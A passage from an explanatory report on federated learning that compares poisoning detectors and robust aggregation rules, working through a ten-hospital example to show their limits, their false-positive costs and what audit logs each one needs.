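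The word "auditor" is misleading here, because this organization produces the scores that determine decisions rather than checking decisions that someone else has made. Its reference update never leaves its own server, so neither the operator nor an excluded hospital can recompute a score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues assume that regulation and its reputation will keep the auditor honest. A consortium that adopts the scheme would need a second party with the right to inspect the auditor's data and records. It would also have to accept that an outsider sees every hospital's updates, which can reveal something about patients.

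The experiments don't show how well the scheme works when the auditor's data come from a different source. The researchers used the same random procedure to divide a standard image collection among 100 devices and the auditor. In one set-up, 79 percent of the auditor's 382 images belonged to a single class, but they still came from the same collection as the devices' images. A real auditor's scans might come from different machines and a different country.

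### Limits that move with the round

An operator who fixes a limit in advance has to guess how large honest scores will be. Many detectors instead calculate the limit from the scores themselves. Han, Wu and colleagues designed one such detector, CustodianFL, to interfere only when something looks wrong (*Kick Bad Guys Out!*, 2026). It calculates its limit in two stages.

In the first stage, the server computes the cosine between each participant's model and two references: the last shared model, and the model that the same participant sent in the previous round. If every cosine is at least γ, a limit the operator sets, the server averages all the updates as usual. If any cosine is lower, it goes on to the second stage. There it scores each participant by the distance between its model and the last shared model, and removes participant i if

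scoreᵢ > μ + λσ

where μ is the mean of all the scores, σ is their standard deviation, and λ is another setting. This is a version of the three-sigma rule, a rule of thumb based on the fact that about 99.7 percent of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

The distance between a participant's model and the shared model it started from is the size of its update, so the ten hospitals' scores are the numbers they sent. These have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 3.33. If λ is 3, the limit is 12.8 and both attackers pass. An extreme score raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so among ten participants no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. A literal three-sigma rule could therefore never exclude any of the ten hospitals, whatever they sent.

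Han and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.5 to 3 with 40 percent of participants malicious, and made 0.5 the default because it worked best. In the hospital example, that value gives a limit of 4.46, which removes the two attackers and keeps the hospital at 3.0.

That setting has a price in rounds without attackers. The paper proves that if scores are normally distributed, the chance of flagging an honest participant is at most

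e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

For λ = 3 this is about 0.15 percent. For λ = 0.5 it is 70 percent, while the exact figure for a normal distribution is 31 percent. Without the two attackers, the eight honest hospitals in the example have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The limit drops to 1.61, and the second stage would now remove the hospital that sent 3.0 as malicious, although it accepted the same update when the attackers were present.

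The first stage is supposed to prevent this by keeping the second stage off in harmless rounds. When Han and colleagues set γ to 0.5, the first stage correctly detected whether an attack was under way at least 93 percent of the time. However, the second stage always runs in the first round, when there is no history for comparison. Han and colleagues also raised λ to 2 for their tests against label flipping. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose λ that way, and in the hospital example a λ of 2 would let both 9s through.

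An auditor who wants to check a moving limit needs the scores of every participant in the round, including those nobody accused. CustodianFL can also produce zero-knowledge proofs that the server applied its rule correctly, but the hospital couldn't learn from such a proof why 1.61 was a reasonable limit.

### Reputation instead of a single verdict

FLARE, by Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, keeps a running reputation for each participant, built from three scores that normally lie between 0 and 1:

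- Consistency is the cosine between the current update and an average of the participant's earlier ones, smoothed over time.
- Statistical normality is 1 as long as the update is within a set distance of the round's mean, and falls off exponentially beyond it.
- Temporal behavior combines how often the participant takes part with how steady its response times are.

The reputation R is a weighted sum of the three. A participant with R at or above a threshold Θ is "trusted" and takes part fully. Between Θ/2 and Θ it is "suspicious" and takes part with a weight of R/Θ. Below Θ/2 it is "untrusted" and the server excludes it. A reputation falls faster than it rises, so an attacker can't regain its influence by behaving well for a few rounds.

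Suppose the hospital with unusual patients scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.3 for normality and 0.8 for temporal behavior. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its reputation is 0.63. If the threshold is 0.7, the hospital keeps 90 percent of its weight. This is milder than expulsion, and probably fairer when the evidence is ambiguous.

It is also harder to explain because the weights change every round, depending on how widely each score varies among participants, how well it separates those who already looked suspicious from the rest, how far training has progressed, and the server's estimate of which attack is under way. If the weights shift to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same hospital with the same three scores has a reputation of 0.52 and keeps only 74 percent of its weight. Using past suspicions to set the weights may also reinforce an early mistake.

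The third score includes factors that have nothing to do with poisoning. A small hospital with an unreliable internet connection loses reputation even if its updates are flawless. Younesi and colleagues defend this penalty by arguing that irregular participation can destabilize training and may indicate an attacker who comes and goes. That may justify giving the hospital less weight, but not telling its patients or partners that it is a suspected poisoner.

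The threshold moves as well:

Θ = base value + γ · (how far training has converged) − δ · (recent share of suspicious updates)

If δ is positive, a surge in suspicious updates lowers the threshold and makes the detector more lenient, the opposite of what most operators would expect. The published description is also inconsistent about the sanction. It gives trusted participants a weight of 1, but its formula for the shared model multiplies each update by the participant's reputation, R. A hospital with a reputation of 0.8 would have a weight of 1 under the first version and 0.8 under the second. An auditor would have to read the code to find out which one the server used.

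### What an explanation explains

All these detectors can show how they calculated a verdict, but a doctor would learn very little from being told "Your cosine was 0.3 and the limit was 0.5." *SHERPA*, by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, aims to give better reasons. It argues that similarity scores don't justify excluding anyone, because two models can have very different parameters and make the same predictions, or nearly identical parameters and make different ones.

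*SHERPA* examines what each participant's model pays attention to. It relies on SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the features of the input according to how much each contributed. For an image, this produces a map of the pixels that counted for or against a given answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. The server runs every participant's model on the same few reference examples.
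2. For each model and each possible answer, it computes a map of the features that mattered.
3. It groups similar maps into clusters. Maps for the same answer should end up together, whichever participant they came from.
4. If a cluster contains maps for different answers, the server adds to the suspicion counts of the participants involved.
5. It excludes participants whose count reaches the average and reduces the weight of the others according to their counts.

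In one experiment, three of ten participants swapped the labels 1 and 7. Their maps for "7" landed among the honest participants' maps for "1", and vice versa. When poisoners instead assigned labels at random, their maps formed a separate cluster with all the labels mixed together. Sandeepa and colleagues conclude that the method can reveal an attacker's intentions, because it shows whether the poisoning was targeted and at which classes.

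This is much better evidence than a cosine similarity. The server could show the hospital a map in which the hospital's model treats the outline of a tumor as a sign of health, and a radiologist could see what was wrong. But the map shows only how the model behaves, and the hospital may have swapped the labels by accident. The term "targeted" describes the pattern of the errors, and accidental label swaps can also produce patterned errors.

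The suspicion counts are weaker evidence than the maps. In the published pseudocode, every participant with a map in a mixed cluster gets a mark, including the honest ones. In the label-swapping case, the marks therefore show that two groups disagree about 1s and 7s, but not which group is wrong. The pseudocode also excludes participants whose count reaches the average. Since at least one count always does, following it literally would exclude someone in every round, even when there is no attack. The reported error rates suggest that the software does better than this on some data. No honest participants were accused in a test on handwritten digits, but 24 percent were accused in a test on network traffic data.

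An operator who has to write to the excluded hospital could make any of four claims, and each requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The score was over the limit | The inputs and settings, so that someone else can repeat the calculation |
| The update is unusual | A comparison with other participants, the hospital's past or reference data |
| The update harms the model | Tests of the shared model with and without the update, on cases that both sides accept |
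| The hospital poisoned the model on purpose | Evidence from inside the hospital, such as who changed the labels and when |

The detectors can support the first two claims. *SHERPA* comes close to supporting the third, because a model that relies on the wrong features will probably make the wrong diagnoses. None of them can support the fourth. A consortium's rules could therefore allow exclusion from a round based on a score alone, but require an investigation before the consortium expels a member or tells anyone outside that the member cheated.

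### What the log should hold

A log that contains only the names of excluded hospitals is useless for checking a verdict. For each round, it should let an outsider start from the same inputs and arrive at the same weights. Whatever the method, that takes the updates, shared models, scores, limits, weights, settings, software version and random seeds that any check of the procedure needs. The log should also hold:

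- a fingerprint of any update whose original is kept elsewhere
- the part of the update that the server examined, such as one layer
- any mean, median or standard deviation used to calculate the limit
- the verdict, and how long any sanction lasts
- the name of anyone who overrode the detector, with the reason

The weight should have its own entry because a detector can remove almost all of a participant's influence without labeling the participant malicious. If FoolsGold gives a hospital a weight of 0.02, the hospital would not appear in a list of exclusions.

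Each method also depends on information from outside the current round, and this is the part that operators are most likely to overlook.

| Method | Further records needed to repeat the calculation |
|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Each participant's total of past updates; the importance given to each parameter; the strength of the final step |
| FLDetector | Earlier updates and shared models; the number of rounds averaged |
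| Loss trends | Each participant's reported losses; both limits; the rounds left on each penalty |
| FLTrust | The root dataset; the settings and random seed of the server's own training |
| FL-OA | The same as for FLTrust, held by the outside auditor; the parameters it selected for each participant |
| CustodianFL | The stored reference models; γ and λ; whether the second stage ran |
| FLARE | Past reputations and average updates; the three weights; response times; the attack the server believed was under way |
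| SHERPA | The reference examples; the SHAP variant; the clustering settings; the suspicion counts |

Some of these records are small. CustodianFL normally examines only the second-to-last layer, which in one of the tested models has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. Others, such as FoolsGold's running total for one hospital, are as large as the model. The server could store just the latest total, but an auditor would then have to either trust it or check it by adding up every earlier update.

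For the simple detector with a limit of 1.5, the core of one entry would fit on a few lines:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Update received | 3.0 |
| Median of the ten updates | 1.05 |
| Score | 1.95 |
| Limit | 1.5, fixed before round 1 |
| Verdict | Over the limit |
| Weight applied | 0 |
| Sanction | Excluded from this round only |
| Combined update | 1.0 |

The verdict is "over the limit" rather than "malicious" because the calculation shows only that 1.95 exceeds the limit of 1.5. The hospital can check the subtraction, ask who chose the limit, and offer its patients' ages as another explanation for the 1.95.

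## How robust aggregation limits harm without naming anyone

When a server combines updates by a robust rule, the operator does not have to justify a limit, because the server does not classify the hospital that sent 3.0 as honest or malicious. The operator declares a formula before training and applies it to whatever updates arrive. The formula has to keep the result close to the honest average of 1.25, whatever the two attackers send.

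### The middle of each parameter

The simplest rules treat every parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two of them. Write uᵢ[k] for the value that participant i sends for parameter k. The coordinate-wise median is

û[k] = median of u₁[k], …, uₙ[k]

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the rest:

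û[k] = (sum of the remaining n − 2f values) / (n − 2f)

Here f is the number of attackers the operator wants to withstand. Both rules work as long as f is less than half of n, so with ten hospitals they tolerate up to four attackers.

The median of the ten numbers is 1.05. The trimmed mean with f = 2 drops 0.8, one of the 0.9s and both 9s, then averages the other six to get 1.38. If the attackers send 2.9 instead, the value that got past the detector, the median is still 1.05 and the trimmed mean is 1.37. But the trimmed mean now drops the honest 3.0 and only one of the attackers' 2.9s, so the other counts in full.

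These rules limit harm because attackers in the minority can't push the middle of a sorted list past the honest values. Whatever the two attackers send, the median stays between 0.95 and 1.05 and the trimmed mean between 0.95 and 1.38.

With several parameters, taking the median of each may produce an update that nobody sent. Suppose three hospitals send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because fitting each hospital's patients requires changing a different parameter. The median of every parameter is 0, so the model doesn't change.

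### Comparing whole updates

The geometric median avoids that outcome by treating each update as a single point. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

û = the y that minimizes ‖y − u₁‖ + … + ‖y − uₙ‖

For the three hospitals, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. Remote updates have less pull on it than on the average because it minimizes the sum of the distances rather than of their squares. With one number per hospital, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the ten hospitals again get 1.05. It also tolerates any number of attackers below half. Software usually has to approximate it in steps, so an auditor who wants to reproduce the same digits needs to know the program's stopping rule.

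Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks one of the updates:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbors. The total is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the combined update.

Blanchard and colleagues scored each update by its distance to only its nearest neighbors, because two attackers could cooperate if all distances counted. One would send an extreme update to drag the center of all the updates away, and the other would send an update at that new center, which the rule would then select.

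With ten hospitals and f = 2, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its six nearest neighbors. An update of 1.0 scores 0.16, the update of 3.0 scores 23.32, and each update of 9 scores 285.70. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score. Two hospitals sent 1.0, and the published rule breaks the tie in favor of the one with the smaller identifier. Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows up to three attackers among ten hospitals.

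A later version of Krum, in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), counts one more neighbor, which extends the guarantee to any f below n/2. On the hospital data, the seventh neighbor of every ordinary hospital is the 3.0. Counting it favors ordinary hospitals closer to 3.0, so this version returns 1.3 instead of 1.0. An auditor who finds "Krum" in a provider's documents should therefore ask which version the server runs.

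Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and the operator chooses m. Keeping eight of the ten gives 1.25, the average of the honest updates. Keeping seven also drops the hospital with unusual patients and gives 1.0.

Centered clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced it as a rule that is cheap to compute and works with secure aggregation. The server starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's combined update, and moves it:

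new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖uᵢ − v‖)

If an update lies further than τ from the reference point, the last factor shortens the difference to τ. With v at 1.0 and τ at 1, the 3.0 and the two 9s all count as 2.0, and the result is 1.3. If the server repeats the step from each new point, the result settles at 1.43. No participant can move the result by more than τ/n in one pass, which is 0.1 here. Even after many passes, a minority of attackers can't move it arbitrarily far, because the honest majority pulls it back at least as hard.

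| Rule | Most attackers it can bear among ten | Result if two attackers send 9 | Result if they send 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 2.80 | 1.58 |
| Median | 4 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 2 (4 with more trimming) | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Krum, original version, f = 2 | 2 (3 with f = 3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping eight | 2 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
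| Centered clipping, one pass | Each moves the result by at most 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

### The guarantee and its size

Allouah and colleagues gave a definition of robustness that covers most of these rules. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group S of n − f updates,

‖û − average of S‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the updates in S from their own average)

The inequality has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. The right-hand side is the spread within the group multiplied by κ, the robustness coefficient. If the honest updates agree closely, the combined update must be close to their average, however extreme the attackers' numbers are. The plain average doesn't provide this guarantee because it has no finite κ.

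With r = f / (n − 2f), Allouah and colleagues proved these coefficients:

- trimmed mean: κ = 6r(1 + r)
- median and geometric median: κ = 4(1 + r)²
- Krum, in the later version: κ = 6(1 + r)

They also proved that no rule can have a κ below r. For two attackers among ten hospitals, r is one third. The average squared distance of the eight honest numbers from 1.25 is 0.46, which turns the coefficients into distances:

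| Rule | κ | Largest error the guarantee permits | Actual error when attackers send 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| Median | 7.11 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Krum, later version | 8.00 | 1.91 | 0.05 |
| Floor for any rule | 0.33 | 0.39 | |

The guarantee is loose for a group this small. It allows a median of 3.05, further from the honest average than the plain average of 2.8, because the formula has to cover every possible set of ten numbers. On these ten, the median can't go above 1.05. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. With four attackers among the ten, r is 2 and the median's coefficient rises from 7.11 to 36, so saying that the median can tolerate four attackers means only that its error stays finite.

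A model trains over many rounds, so the error in one round isn't the whole story. Allouah and colleagues follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as its parameters change and from which participants compute their updates. At a good solution the gradient of the honest participants' average error is close to zero. After T rounds of training on full datasets, they prove

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + C / T

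where C depends on the starting model and on how smooth the error function is, and G² is a limit on how much the honest participants' gradients differ. More training makes the second term as small as the operator likes. The first term stays.

### An error that no rule removes

The first term reflects a limit that applies to every rule. Suppose eight hospitals send 1.0 and two send 3.0, and consider two explanations:

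- The two hospitals that sent 3.0 are poisoners. The honest average is 1.0.
- The two hospitals that sent 3.0 treat children and are honest. Two of the eight that sent 1.0 are poisoners who imitate the majority. The honest average is 1.5.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any given rule must return the same answer in both. That answer will be at least 0.25 away from the truth in one of them. A rule that meets the definition of robustness must return exactly 1.0, because the honest hospitals agree perfectly in the first case. It is therefore wrong by 0.5 in the second case.

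Repeating the round doesn't help if all ten hospitals keep sending the same numbers. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, use this kind of argument to prove that, for a broad class of training methods, the final error can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of

(f / n) · ζ² / μ

where ζ² measures how much honest participants differ and μ describes the shape of the error function. A detector that sees only the updates faces the same limit.

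When participants' data are alike, the outlook is much better. Yin and colleagues studied participants who each hold N examples from one common distribution, with a share α of the participants malicious. For well-behaved error functions, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

α / √N + 1 / √(nN)

and no method can do better in general. The median has an extra term of order 1/N. If every hospital quadruples its records, the trimmed mean's error halves, attackers included. If the hospitals have genuinely different patients, more records of the same kind leave the disagreement between them untouched.

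Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbor mixing to improve rules such as the median and Krum. The server first replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies the rule. On the hospital data, all eight honest numbers become 1.25 and the two 9s become 3.29, so the median is 1.25. If the attackers send 2.9 instead, the median after mixing is 1.24. Mixing reduces the coefficients of the median and Krum to the order of f/n, the best any rule can achieve apart from constant factors.

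### What the 2026 proof adds for Multi-Krum

Many engineers prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it discards less data, but the theory behind it developed slowly. The 2017 guarantee applied to a version that picks one update, removes it and repeats until it has m updates, provided that n − m > 2f + 2. With ten hospitals (n) and two attackers (f), the operator could keep at most three updates (m). Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the simpler version, which computes the scores once and keeps the best m updates, was also safe.

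In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that the simpler version is robust for any m up to n − f. They present this as the first proof for Multi-Krum, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a close variant. They also introduced κ*, the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule. Earlier papers proved only that some κ was large enough, so operators couldn't tell whether one rule was safer than another or just had a tighter proof.

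Bareilles and colleagues enclose κ* between two bounds. For ten hospitals and two attackers, their formulas give:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.00 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping eight | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Multi-Krum has the better upper bound, and in this example the bound starts to improve once the server keeps five updates. But the two ranges overlap, so the proof doesn't show that Multi-Krum is safer than Krum in the worst case. The exact κ* values of the median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean are also unknown.

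In the example behind Multi-Krum's lower bound, six honest hospitals send 0, two honest hospitals send −1, and two attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers are a little closer to the majority than the honest minority is, so Multi-Krum keeps both attackers, and its list of omitted hospitals contains only the two honest outliers. The algorithm returns almost 0.25, when the honest average is −0.25.

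### Small pushes in every round

Even with a bound on each round, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction every time. Participants usually compute each update from a random sample of their data, so even honest updates vary from round to round, and that variation can hide a small push. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that an attacker can cause a permanent error under any rule that ignores which participant sent which update, even if all participants have the same kind of data. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all such rules.

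Their remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its updates:

message now = β · previous message + (1 − β) · new update

where β is between 0 and 1. Random variation largely cancels out in such an average, while a steady push remains and becomes easier for the rule to limit. Farhadkhani and colleagues later showed that a trimmed mean combined with momentum reaches the best possible order of error for the functions they study.

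The server still doesn't have to identify the attackers, but the same participants have to take part repeatedly. The approach therefore suits ten hospitals much better than phones that take part once. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that the attackers are the same participants throughout. If different participants can be malicious in each round, their lower bound applies even to methods that use information from earlier rounds.

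### Is poisoned data less harmful than an invented update?

The guarantees above hold no matter what attackers send. Data poisoning is a more restricted threat, so an operator who expects nothing else might reasonably wonder whether a robust rule is worth using.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that plain averaging can withstand wrong labels better than robust aggregation does. They assume that wrong labels can move a participant's gradient only a limited distance from the honest average, and prove this for a simple type of classifier. Under that assumption, the plain average has a better error bound than the leading robust rules if honest participants differ enough from one another. Their experiments, with 10 percent of participants poisoned, are consistent with this result.

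In the hospital example, suppose wrong labels move the two poisoned hospitals' updates only to 1.5. The plain average is then 1.30, just 0.05 from the honest average. The median is 1.05, which is 0.20 away, because it gives almost no weight to the honest update of 3.0. The plain average loses this advantage when an attacker edits the update directly and sends 9.

Farhadkhani and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they place no limit on how far poisoned data can move an update. Under that assumption, fully poisoned datasets and arbitrary updates lead to the same order of unavoidable training error. A rule that achieves the best order against arbitrary updates therefore also achieves it against poisoned data, so defending against arbitrary updates is not excessive. The two papers don't contradict each other. An operator has to judge how far bad data could move an update in its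 own system, and can infer little about fabricated scans in a large network from a proof for label flips in a simple classifier.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare concentrated with scattered poisoning. An attacker might corrupt all the records at two of ten hospitals (concentrated) or a fifth of the records at all ten (scattered). The harm from concentrated poisoning depends on how much the hospitals differ, while the harm from scattered poisoning depends on how much records vary within a hospital. They conclude that concentrated poisoning is worse when participants are very different. With scattered poisoning, there are no malicious hospitals to identify, because every hospital is honest but has some corrupted records.

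So far the comparison concerns how well the model fits its training data. Doctors care about new patients. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, examined stability, meaning how much the model's loss on any one case can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. An unstable model may perform worse on new cases than on its training data. They studied a rule that averages the n − f updates that vary least among themselves, and found that attackers add instability of the order

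- f / (n − f) if they can only poison data
- √(f / (n − 2f)) if they can send anything, proved when at least a third of participants are malicious

With four attackers among ten hospitals, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, before constant factors. They differ because an attacker who can send anything can watch the honest updates and respond when one record changes. An attacker who can only poison data can't respond this way, because the data must be chosen before training starts.

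Boudou and colleagues also simulated 15 participants with one to seven attackers, and arbitrary updates did more harm than poisoned data did at every number. They have not proved whether the gap is only a difference in constants or grows in the same way when attackers make up less than one third of participants, as with two attackers among ten. Still, the result gives operators a reason to make participants prove that they ran the agreed program on fixed data. An attacker could then still poison the data but could no longer send arbitrary updates.

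### What each rule leaves in the log

If the server stores its inputs, an auditor can repeat any of these calculations. The aggregation rule affects what the calculation reveals about one hospital.

| Rule | What the log can show about one hospital |
|---|---|
| Median | For each parameter, whether its value was in the middle |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, whether the server kept or dropped its value |
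| Geometric median | Its distance from the result, and so its effective weight |
| Krum | Its score, and whether the server chose it |
| Multi-Krum | Its score, and whether it was among the m the server kept |
| Centered clipping | How much the server shortened its pull |

The median and the trimmed mean make a separate choice for every parameter. In a model with 100 million parameters, the server may drop a hospital's value for one parameter and keep it for the next, so there is no single answer to whether it excluded the hospital. The operator can instead report the percentage of each hospital's values that the server dropped. A rule that trims two values from each end of ten drops 40 percent of all values, and ten similar hospitals would each lose about that share. A hospital that loses 90 percent has unusually little influence, whether because of an attack or unusual patients. Calculating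 the percentage takes little computation while the server still holds the updates.

Adding nearest neighbor mixing makes the record harder to read. Each number going into the median then combines values from eight hospitals, so the log must also list the neighbors used for each number.

Multi-Krum is the borderline case between tolerance and detection. Its guarantee limits the error in the result, as with the other tolerance-based rules, but its log resembles a detector's because it scores every hospital and lists those left out. The operator's choice of m determines how many are left out. With m = 8, the server leaves out two hospitals in every round, even when nobody attacks. Over 1,000 rounds, the log would contain 2,000 omissions, none of which would be a finding of misconduct.

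The list can also be wrong when the result is accurate. If both attackers send 2.9 and the server keeps eight updates, it keeps those from the seven ordinary hospitals and one attacker. It excludes the honest hospital that sent 3.0 and the other attacker, which lost the tie. The combined update is 1.24, almost exactly the honest average of 1.25. An operator who treated the excluded hospitals as suspects would investigate an honest hospital and miss one of the attackers. The log should therefore label excluded updates "not selected" and include their scores.

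### Easy to check, easy to overlook a minority

A fixed rule has advantages for an auditor. Blanchard and colleagues define the server's rule as a deterministic function of the updates, so the same updates always give the same result. The median has no threshold that an operator could adjust after seeing the numbers, and the trimmed mean has one main setting, f, which the operator can publish before training. The operator can also point to a published proof. A detector such as FLARE requires far more records than a fixed rule.

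The auditor can establish that the server took the median correctly, but not how far the median was from the honest average. The error the proof allows depends on the spread among the honest updates, which was 0.46 in the example, and nobody can calculate that spread without knowing which hospitals are honest. The guarantee also holds only if there are no more than f attackers, which the auditor can't confirm from the log.

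A more serious objection is that the rule can suppress honest minorities' input without leaving any sign. If the hospital with unusual patients had sent 1.2 or 300 instead of 3.0, the median would still have been 1.05.

Karimireddy and colleagues produced an extreme case of this using handwritten digits and no attackers. They made the classes very unequal, with one accounting for half the examples, another for a quarter, and so on. Updates from the same class resembled each other, and the median, the geometric median and Krum kept settling on those from the two largest classes. As a result, the models learned only those two of the ten classes. The researchers note that such rules may be adequate for standard image tasks if each update draws on many examples, which evens out the differences. Using more examples per update would help if every hospital had a few children among its patients,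 but it would do little for a hospital that treats only children, because its average update would still be unusual.

The rules differ in how much they reduce this hospital's influence. Centered clipping always leaves it some, though no more than an attacker gets. The trimmed mean keeps the hospital's 3.0 when the attackers send 9 and drops it when they send 2.9, so the hospital's influence depends on what the attackers do. With any of these rules, a correct calculation shows only that the server processed the numbers as promised. To find out how that affected patients, the operator has to test the model separately on each hospital's cases. The consortium can make those tests a condition of using the rule.

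## What false positives and false negatives cost

A detector can wrongly exclude an honest hospital because its patients are unusual, or it can miss a poisoner. A stricter detector wrongly excludes more hospitals and misses fewer poisoners, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful exclusions to accept for each additional poisoner caught.

### When exclusion is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a participant is malicious, given everything the operator has observed. Let C_FP be the cost of excluding an honest participant (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of keeping a malicious one (a false negative). Exclusion is a mistake only if the participant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Keeping the participant has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Exclusion is therefore cheaper when

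(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If an undetected poisoner and a wrongful exclusion do equal harm, the operator should exclude anyone who is more likely malicious than not. The probability of malice needed for exclusion falls to 10 percent if the undetected poisoner does nine times as much harm, and rises to 90 percent if the wrongful exclusion does.

A false negative harms everyone who relies on the model, while a false positive mostly harms the excluded hospital and its patients. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) list the harms to a wrongly excluded participant as damage to reputation, exclusion from future projects, lost payments and fewer chances to collaborate. They urge developers to ask whether the harm of excluding a legitimate participant outweighs the risk from an undetected attacker, which is the same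 comparison as in the formula. An operator who counts only its own losses will probably set C_FP too low, since it loses just one contribution out of ten.

The formula also requires the probability that a participant is malicious, and a detector's score isn't a probability. To convert a score, such as a distance of 1.95 from the median, into one, the operator needs to know how often honest and malicious participants get such scores and how many participants are malicious.

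### Why most flagged participants may be honest

Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and a detector flags 95 percent of the malicious participants and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 19 malicious participants and 49 honest ones, so only 28 percent of the 68 flagged participants would be malicious.

By the cost rule, excluding all 68 is still right if an undetected poisoner does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion. That is plausible when the participants are phones, because their owners won't notice that the server ignored one update. But an operator who called all 68 participants poisoners would be wrong about 49 of them.

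Real detectors can have much higher false-positive rates. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested eight defenses in *FedSurrogate*, using 20 participants who held different mixtures of image classes. Four were planting a backdoor. FLAME, which drops updates outside the main group, caught nearly every attacker but flagged about 32 percent of the honest participants. Their own method, FedSurrogate, flagged 1 to 9 percent of honest participants.

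The next table applies their results for one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 to groups with fewer attackers, assuming that the detectors' error rates stay the same. It gives the share of flagged participants who are actually attackers.

| Malicious participants | Example detector (95% caught, 5% falsely flagged) | FedSurrogate (99.8%, 9.1%) | FLAME (99.8%, 31.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in 1,000 | 83% | 73% | 44% |
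| 20 in 1,000 | 28% | 18% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |

A detector's precision can therefore be far higher in an experiment where a fifth of the participants are malicious than it would be in practice. *TinyGuard* (2026) reports a precision of about 0.80 in such an experiment, meaning that about four out of five flagged participants were malicious. If the detector caught every attacker, it also flagged about 6 percent of honest participants. At the same rates, with 20 attackers among 1,000 participants, its precision would drop to about 0.25.

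*TinyGuard* also provides some evidence that detection doesn't always get worse when participants' data differ more. Its precision was 0.81 when the data differed greatly and 0.80 when they differed less. But the attackers in that test reversed the sign of their updates, which is fairly easy to spot, so the result may not hold for attackers who imitate unusual participants.

An operator may face no attack most of the time, and every flag raised then is false. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that researchers evaluate almost all backdoor defenses only on models that contain a backdoor, and don't report how often the defenses flag clean ones. An operator can't estimate the cost of false positives without that figure.

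### What the two errors do to the model

The two errors also damage the model in different ways. These are further results from the same backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 in the experiments by Abacha and colleagues:

| Defense | Attackers caught | Honest participants flagged | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | | | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 90.1% | 99.7% |
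| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| Snowball (a variant) | 100% | 87.6% | 69.9% | 5.0% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

FLShield missed most attackers, which left the backdoor in place but barely changed accuracy. Snowball caught every attacker but flagged seven out of eight honest participants, and accuracy fell by 20 points. With FLAME, accuracy fell by 7 points, probably because it both discards honest updates and adds noise.

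FLAME's false-positive rate stayed between 31.4 and 32.0 percent across four image collections and three attacks, or about five of the 16 honest participants each time. This consistency suggests that the rate comes mostly from the way FLAME forms its main group. An operator using FLAME would exclude about the same number of honest hospitals in every round whatever their patients were like, though unusual patients might determine which hospitals were excluded.

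FedSurrogate's low false positive rate depends partly on careful tuning. Raising one of its settings from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the rate from 24.7 to 3.7 percent, while the share of attackers caught stayed at 99.8 percent. The researchers could choose the best value because they knew who the attackers were, which an operator does not.

### Ten flags are not always ten pieces of evidence

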